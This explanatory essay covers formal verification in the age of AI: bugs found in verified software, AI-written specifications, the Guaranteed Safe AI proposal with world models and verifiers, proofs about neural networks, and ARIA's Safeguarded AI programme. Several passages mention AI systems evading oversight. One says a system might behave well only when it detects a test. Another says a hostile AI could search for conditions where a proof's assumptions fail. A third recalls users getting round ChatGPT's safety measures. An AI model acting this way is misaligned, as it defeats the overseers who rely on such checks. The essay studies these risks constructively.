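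The agents also proved theorems about DEFLATE, the format in which zlib stores compressed data; Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes; and CRC32, a checksum used to detect damaged files. A proof that the output follows the DEFLATE format would rule out a compressor that returns its input unchanged. But it wouldn't guarantee smaller files, because a program can store data uncompressed within the format, as zlib does at level 0.

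In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan (kirancodes) describes setting a Claude agent to attack lean-zip in April. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation beforehand, because Claude might give up if it learned that the code was supposed to be perfect. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million runs. It found two faults, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

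One bug was in the part that opens ZIP archives. Each file in an archive has a header that gives the size of its compressed data. Lean-zip requested that much memory without checking that the archive was that large, so a 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The agents hadn't proved any theorems about this part.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. When a program requests n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. The fault affected every version of Lean at the time.

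Both faults start from the same unchecked number. Proving that lean-zip never requests more memory than the archive could need would have required the agents to add a check, and that check would have protected lean-zip from both faults. But no proof about lean-zip could have fixed the runtime for other Lean programs.

Gopinathan considers the lack of errors in the verified code the more remarkable finding, and that seems right, since compression libraries written in C have had memory bugs for decades. But the theorems don't fully explain it, because the Lean language itself prevents most memory errors, even in unverified programs.

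### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) had earlier found bugs in much the same places. It used testing and code review to find 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research systems in which several computers cooperate to store data. Each system came with a machine-checked proof.

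Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk. The proofs assumed, for example, that this code would save and restore data correctly. In Verdi, a crash at the wrong moment could lose data, and an unusually large message could bring a server down. Three bugs were in specifications. One specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once, although its designers had intended it to. The other two bugs were in the tools that ran the verification, which could report success after the prover had crashed.

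The team found no bugs in the protocols themselves, the rules by which the computers agree with one another. Protocols are hard to get right, and ordinary systems of this kind often have protocol bugs. Gopinathan recalls a similar result from 2011, when researchers tested CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. They found bugs in its unverified front end but none in the verified passes that optimise code.

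Verified code has a very good record where the proofs apply, but the samples are small and nobody knows how many bugs the testers missed. The record is less reassuring about security than about reliability, because an attacker can look for the unverified part of a program and concentrate on that. Ordinary users may never send a server a malformed message or open an archive with an absurd header, so they benefit fully from the verified part.

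Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, described a similar experience to Inc. Russia. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more defects in the verified code. Wilson sells testing, but it is hard to dispute that people should keep testing software after proving something about it, especially where verified code interacts with anything unverified.

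### The objection of 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification would never work. They said mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. The proof of a real program would be too long and boring for anyone to do this, they argued, so it would never deserve the same confidence.

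They also objected that real programs change all the time, and a small change can ruin a long proof. They also argued that the step from what people informally want to a specification can't itself be a formal proof.

Proof checkers answer the complaint that nobody will read proofs about software. A small program checked seL4's 200,000 lines of proof, so nobody had to read them. AI strengthens this answer because it can write the tedious proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker catches their mistakes. Understanding the proof also matters less in software than in mathematics, because people want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true but are usually content to know that a program can't overwrite its own memory.

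Proofs are still hard to maintain as code and tools change. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The code hadn't changed, but the newest version of the prover could no longer complete the proof. Ochem, a manager at the company that makes the tools, could never spare the several days needed to repair it, until an AI agent could take on the job. According to Inc. Russia, Apple updates its verified cryptography library cautiously because each new audit takes so long. If agents can repair most proofs overnight, updates become much easier. A member of the SymCrypt team told de Moura that they already verify code faster than they can write it.

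But AI doesn't remove the informal step. The best answer may be to give specifications the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought proofs needed. Many projects rely on the official RISC-V model, so many people have reason to examine it, argue about it and correct it. The property "this program never misuses memory" has had decades of such attention, but the specification of one company's billing system will never attract that many readers.

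### Who writes the specification?

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, somebody has to decide what "correct" means, including whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether one part of the program may ever have to wait for another, and what should happen when memory runs out. The code alone may not settle these questions, because it shows what the program does, which may differ from what the programmer wanted.

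An experiment of Anthropic's gives some idea of how much this knowledge is worth. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports on 21 known logic bugs, cases where a program breaks one of its own rules without necessarily crashing. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty code and asked for an input that would expose each bug:

| Method | Given only the code | Also given the broken rule |
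|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The informal proofs missed most of the bugs until they used the right specification, and then they found them all. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of specifications, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that the program broke. Someone writing a specification in advance has to think of that rule along with all the others.

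AI systems can write specifications, but studies differ on how good those specifications are. In the CLEVER test, Claude wrote specifications that were "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems, according to ScienceToStartup. CLEVER's own scoring, which requires a proof that the new specification is equivalent to a hidden reference version, also accepted 81.3%. The other specifications were not necessarily wrong, since two reasonable people may specify a vague request differently. But these are short programs described in plain English, which is about the easiest case there is.

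The results for larger systems are much worse. Tolmach and Klaus discuss SysMoBench, which tests how well AI models can describe real distributed systems in a formal language called TLA+. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for grammar but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, it essentially reproduced the specification from the appendix of a famous paper on the algorithm Etcd uses. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A formal model of another system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes in a set, whereas the real code overwrites them. Someone could write a valid proof about either model and still learn little about the software.

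Automatic review doesn't catch all of this. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI-written specifications for Verus left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. Bursuc and colleagues also screened their specifications with an AI judge, but when people inspected a sample of the successful solutions, they found that roughly a quarter had proved something other than the intended property, because the specification was too weak (about 9%) or a poor translation (another 15%).

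How much harm a flawed specification does depends on what it is used for. Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude formalize one of the company's own software packages, which led to 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. A flawed specification does little harm in such work, because if it leads to a false alarm, a programmer can run the code and see that nothing goes wrong. But when a proof succeeds and people stop looking for bugs because of it, nothing prompts them to notice a mistake in the specification. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that AI-written specifications could give developers a false sense of security.

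It is safer to let AI draft the specification and have people approve it. In the Signal project, a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the prover agents couldn't change the approved version. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. This is a good use of reviewers' limited time if the agents flag the code that most needs human review.

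It also helps to choose theorems that people can judge without reading the program. One of Cedar's theorems is that if any rule forbids a request, the system refuses it, even if other rules allow it. A security manager can understand that sentence and object if it is wrong. Such theorems are useful even though they don't describe everything Cedar does.

Other requirements are hard to specify formally. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that programmers can't list every way real users will surprise them. A payment system can follow its specification perfectly and still send money to a criminal who has persuaded a customer to approve the transfer.

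## Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

A proof about an image decoder can cover every possible input file. An AI system that balances a power grid or advises patients is harder to prove safe, because people care about how it affects the grid or the patients. Proving anything about those effects requires a mathematical description of the part of the world the system acts on.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes the best-known way to prove that an AI system is safe. It calls a system "guaranteed safe" if the system comes with a reliable numerical limit on the risk of harm, ideally one that has been proved.

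### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The guarantee needs a world model, which describes what may happen after each action the AI system could take, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. A verifier then calculates how likely the system is to break the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines along its corridors, and the specification is that the robot must never hit anyone while it is moving. In the world model, the robot takes one second to stop and travels half a metre in that time, it sees everyone around it, and nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. While the robot brakes, the gap between it and a person can shrink by at most 2.5 metres. A robot that brakes whenever somebody comes within 2.5 metres will therefore have stopped by the time anyone can reach it.

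The model allows people to move in any direction at any speed up to the limit, and the theorem holds for all of these movements, so the proof doesn't depend on predicting where anybody will go. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way because human behaviour is too complex for a model that is both accurate and readable. Allowing for every movement makes the robot cautious. A nurse who runs at 6 metres per second falls outside the model, but raising the limit to cover her would mean braking 6.5 metres away from people, and in a busy corridor the robot would hardly ever move.

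Nobody has to understand the robot's navigation software, which could be a large neural network, as long as a simpler program enforces the braking rule. In the general plan, the verifier likewise checks what the AI system proposes to do and blocks anything it can't approve.

Each ingredient can be weak or strong. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on numbered scales, from which these are examples:

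| Ingredient | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proved bound, with a proof short enough for people to check |

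The usual alternative is testing, which has well-known limits. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Good results can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. It takes about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is lower, and that confidence applies only to similar roads and drivers. An AI system that can recognise a test is even harder to evaluate, because it might behave well only when it detects one.

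### What the bound leaves out

The verifier's result is conditional: if world model M is right, the chance that the system violates specification S is at most p.

Let q be the chance that M is wrong in a way that matters. In the worst case, the system violates S whenever M is wrong, so all we know is that the real risk is at most

(1 − q)p + q

Suppose the verifier proves that p is one in a million, and the engineers think there is a 1% chance, q, that M is wrong. The upper limit on the real risk is then about 1.0001%, or 10,000 times p. A proof that made p a thousand times smaller would hardly change this limit, while lowering q from 1% to 0.01% would reduce it almost a hundredfold.

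The worst case may overstate the risk, since an inaccurate model doesn't always lead to an accident. If it does so one time in ten, the limit falls to about 0.1%, which is still a thousand times p. But people have to estimate q from experience with the model, because the proof doesn't supply it, so the final number depends partly on the sort of evidence the proof was meant to improve on.

A safety proof based on an imperfect model gives a weaker guarantee the longer the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a system is provably safe in the model for n steps, it is safe in the real world for those steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000 steps. A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in under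 three hours.

They therefore recommend checking the model while the system runs. If the hospital robot's brakes start taking longer than the model allows, a monitor could switch it to a slower backup mode. (Switching a system off isn't always safe, as with a car on a motorway.) Approving the system for an hour at a time also helps if somebody checks the model before each renewal. Without that check, the total risk stays the same.

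None of this covers a mistake in S. A robot that never hits anyone could still park in front of an emergency exit.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems

In their 2023 paper *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro had made a much stronger claim. They argued that mathematical proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any task, and that proofs could counter every danger in a broad survey of AI catastrophes.

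One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it, and releases it from drones. They want every step to require a proof of safety. The computer chips wouldn't run an uncertified AI system, the design program wouldn't produce a virus without a proof that the virus was harmless, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones wouldn't work without proofs of their own.

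Such a scheme needs trustworthy hardware as well as software, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical behaviour of the machines. For example, repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, but a proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps its contents. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to start with simple parts, such as sensors and memory chips, prove from physics that each meets its specification, and build larger systems from them. Each part would erase its secret keys if somebody tampered with it.

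Their central argument is that however intelligent an AI system is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". This is true wherever the theorem's assumptions hold. But a hostile AI system can look for a situation in which an assumption fails, as the people who flipped bits in memory did, and a more intelligent system would be better at finding one. In the notation above, q goes up as the opponent gets smarter, even though p stays the same.

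In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Tegmark proposes making it illegal to build AGI without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies can't sell a drug without them. The comparison is a good argument for requiring numbers but a weaker one for requiring proofs, because the numbers for drugs come from trials on patients rather than from a model of the human body.

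### What can people prove about a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function, so people can prove some things about it without modelling the world. The most common goal is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer.

Consider a tiny network with one input, x. It computes two intermediate values:

- a is x, or 0 if x is negative
- b is x − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative

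The network answers "yes" if a − b is more than 0.35. We want to prove that it answers "yes" for every x from 0.4 to 0.6.

A quick method is to track the range of each value. Here a is between 0.4 and 0.6, and b is between 0 and 0.1, so a − b is between 0.3 and 0.6. The lower bound is too loose, since 0.3 is below 0.35. The method treats a and b as independent, although b is large only when a is large too.

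Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem. When x is at most 0.5, b is 0, so a − b equals x, which is at least 0.4. When x is above 0.5, a − b equals x − (x − 0.5), which is 0.5. The network therefore always outputs "yes".

Splitting gives exact answers but can be very slow, because every unit that may switch between its two formulas can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such units could have up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Verifiers use methods that rule out most of them at once. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved properties of networks of this size from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. They could show, for example, that a network gives suitable advice for a range of sensor readings. To show that two aircraft won't collide, they would also have needed a model of the aircraft.

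For larger networks, researchers often settle for a statistical guarantee. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter ran an image classifier on many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and took the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, no change to the picture below a certain size can alter it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method gave a correct answer that was guaranteed against changes of size up to 0.5 for 49% of images.

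The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly across them alters each by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The guarantee therefore covers some invisible tampering, but not a photograph of the same object from another angle.

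Another line of work tries to prove how accurate a network is overall. One way is to run it on every possible input. If the task is to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 inputs, or about 17 million, which is manageable. With ten numbers there are more than 10^18, which is too many to run.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2024 paper by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, looks for shorter proofs of how well a network performs. The team trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest number in a list. If researchers know how the network does this, they can prove a bound on each part of the mechanism and combine the bounds instead of checking every list. The team tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding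 of the network, and a more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds.

The main obstacle was the small errors left over after the researchers had explained the mechanism. Suppose there are 100 errors, each +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1. But a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a sum of 1, ten times as large. Large language models have vastly more parts, so such errors have many more chances to build up.

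Replacing a neural network with a program may be easier than proving something about the network. Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers and wrote it as a Python program. His team then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the network's training data. The proof applies to the program, so users have to run the program instead of the network. This works for addition, but nobody knows whether a verifiable program could do most of what a language model does.

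### Harm, biology and faulty sensors

Andrew Dickson, one of the plan's most detailed critics, thinks strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are very unlikely in the near future. He objects to the world model and the specification, not to proofs about code.

There is no agreed definition of harm to put in the specification. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, which can be a genuine photograph in a misleading context. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition based on cause and effect, in which an action causes harm if it leads to a worse outcome than some default and a different action would have led to a better one.

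Suppose a medical AI system picks a treatment that leaves a patient with a quality of life of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another treatment would have led to 0.8. If the default is 0.7, the system harmed the patient. If the default is 0.4, because most people with this disease do badly, it didn't. This definition of harm is precise, but people can still disagree about the default and the scale. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

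They also reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't specific to theirs. In narrow cases, people can often avoid defining harm in general. For example, we can specify that a car mustn't hit anything without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian. This is a good answer for cars, but a general assistant can do harm in too many ways for anyone to list.

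The objection about the physical world is strongest in biology. One of the plan's examples is a system that limits the risk from any DNA sequence somebody asks to make. Dickson argues that you would have to simulate an unfamiliar virus in a human body for years to predict reliably what it would do. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, whereas a human body has trillions of cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, compares what such proofs require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

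Omohundro replies that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. If a weight bounces on a spring without friction, its total energy never changes, so we can prove that its speed will never exceed a certain limit without calculating its path. He adds that engineers have precise rules for building safe bridges, and that many such bridges have lasted for centuries. An AI system, he argues, could prove that its design follows those rules. Another critic answers that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that an AI system with the goal of making it collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still falls.

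Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict only that one plan will work, while a verifier has to rule out every plan that might. They are more convincing when they say that any safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires people to write them down. This is a reason to make models explicit, but an explicit model's predictions can still be wrong.

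A narrower specification requires modeling much less biology. A DNA synthesis machine that provably refuses to make a fixed list of known pathogens wouldn't need a model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues list such machines among the easier early projects. However, that guarantee would offer no protection against a new virus.

Even a perfect model needs accurate measurements. A thermostat whose sensor reads two degrees too low can follow its specification exactly and still keep the room two degrees too warm. In biology, the amount of data is also a problem. In 2024, a team at Google and Harvard published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

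Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the laws of physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells. They recommend inferring such facts from data and allowing generously for uncertainty. This works when people know how large the errors can be. If the hospital robot's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, the robot can start braking at 2.8 metres instead of 2.5. It doesn't work if something has covered the sensor and its readings show an empty corridor.

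Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and users of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Dalrymple and colleagues had presented proofs as certificates that rival companies or countries could check with little trust in one another. Rivals could check the mathematics this way, but someone would still have to inspect the hardware.

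Dickson also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time. He expected it to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. So far he has been right about the order. AI systems now write millions of lines of checked proof, but their formal models of distributed systems often don't match the real code.

### How ARIA changed its plan

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed it at first, and Bengio joined as scientific director. t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* reports that they wanted to build a "gatekeeper" AI system to check whether other AI systems were safe to use in areas such as transport and energy. The gatekeeper was still hypothetical at the time.

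The work began in mid-2024 and originally had three parts. The first would develop a language and software for world models, specifications and proofs, the second would train AI systems to use them, and the third would try the results on real problems. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced two of the nine teams working on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One team wanted to use AI to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries across Britain's power grid. Grid operators hadn't adopted this kind of AI because it lacked safety guarantees.

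In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would select none of the applicants. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the software tools instead.

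ARIA next changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a restricted, guaranteed channel instead of a general chatbot, but companies had meanwhile made risky general models widely available. Nora Ammann then took over as director and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann writes in the revised plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

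The programme was originally meant to prove that AI itself was safe, but it now mostly uses AI to prove that other things are safe. Cancelling the training work looks like a good decision, given how quickly general models learned to write proofs. Moving away from gatekeepers is more of a setback for the original idea. But ARIA cites the speed of AI progress and the lack of agreement as its reasons, so the change doesn't show that a gatekeeper is technically impossible.

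As of late 2026, ARIA is still building and testing an open-source toolkit that it wants large groups of AI agents to use to write and check formal models and proofs. It is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the May call for security projects also offered £2–3 million for a "red team" to attack the verified products. That is money well spent, because attackers will test the assumptions behind the proofs. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

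Building a world model can take a lot of work. In one of the earlier application projects, a team led by the start-up HASH set out to model the supply of medicines. They interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of how supply chains operate. Even with better theorem provers, the team would still need those interviews.

### Which uses have the best support?

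Secure infrastructure comes first because the properties to be proved are those of code or hardware, for which exact models exist, and because verified software has already resisted skilled attackers. Even *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Verified components can also help contain an unverified AI system. For example, a verified firewall could limit which computers an AI agent can reach, though it wouldn't stop the agent from misusing a permitted connection.

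The next best-supported safety claims are about narrow controllers, provided that engineers understand the physics well. Suppose x is a machine's distance from its target position, and a neural network chooses a correction at each step. If we can prove that every correction is in the right direction and between 0.5 and 1.5 times x, then each step at least halves the distance. After ten steps, the distance is less than a thousandth of what it was.

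The real machine will also shake a little. If vibration can add as much as 0.1 to the distance at each step, the new distance is at most 0.1 more than half the old one. Once the distance is 0.2 or less, it stays there, because half of 0.2 is 0.1, and adding 0.1 gives 0.2. This proves a limit that holds for all time without predicting the individual vibrations, as long as none is larger than 0.1.

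Engineers call a quantity that keeps shrinking in this way a Lyapunov function. For a complicated system such as a power grid, finding one by hand may be hopeless. Ammann wants to train a second neural network to find it and have a small trusted program check the result. As with Lean proofs, the search doesn't have to be reliable as long as the check is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues cite existing work of this kind on aircraft and self-driving cars, but that work covers particular controllers under stated conditions. A car also shares the road with people who may do things the mathematical model doesn't include.

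Proofs of bounded properties of neural networks rank below proofs about controllers, mainly because the provable properties are often not the ones people want. A proof that invisible noise won't change an image classifier's output is sometimes useful, especially against deliberate tampering, but most mistakes in ordinary use have other causes. Proofs about networks are most useful as parts of a larger argument, such as a proof that a controller's correction always stays within the required range.

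The claim that a general AI system can be proven broadly harmless has the least support. Nobody has a specification that covers the advice a chatbot gives to millions of people, or a world model that predicts what they will do with it. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply either one. Dalrymple told The Guardian that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that he thought the next best thing was to "control and mitigate the downsides".
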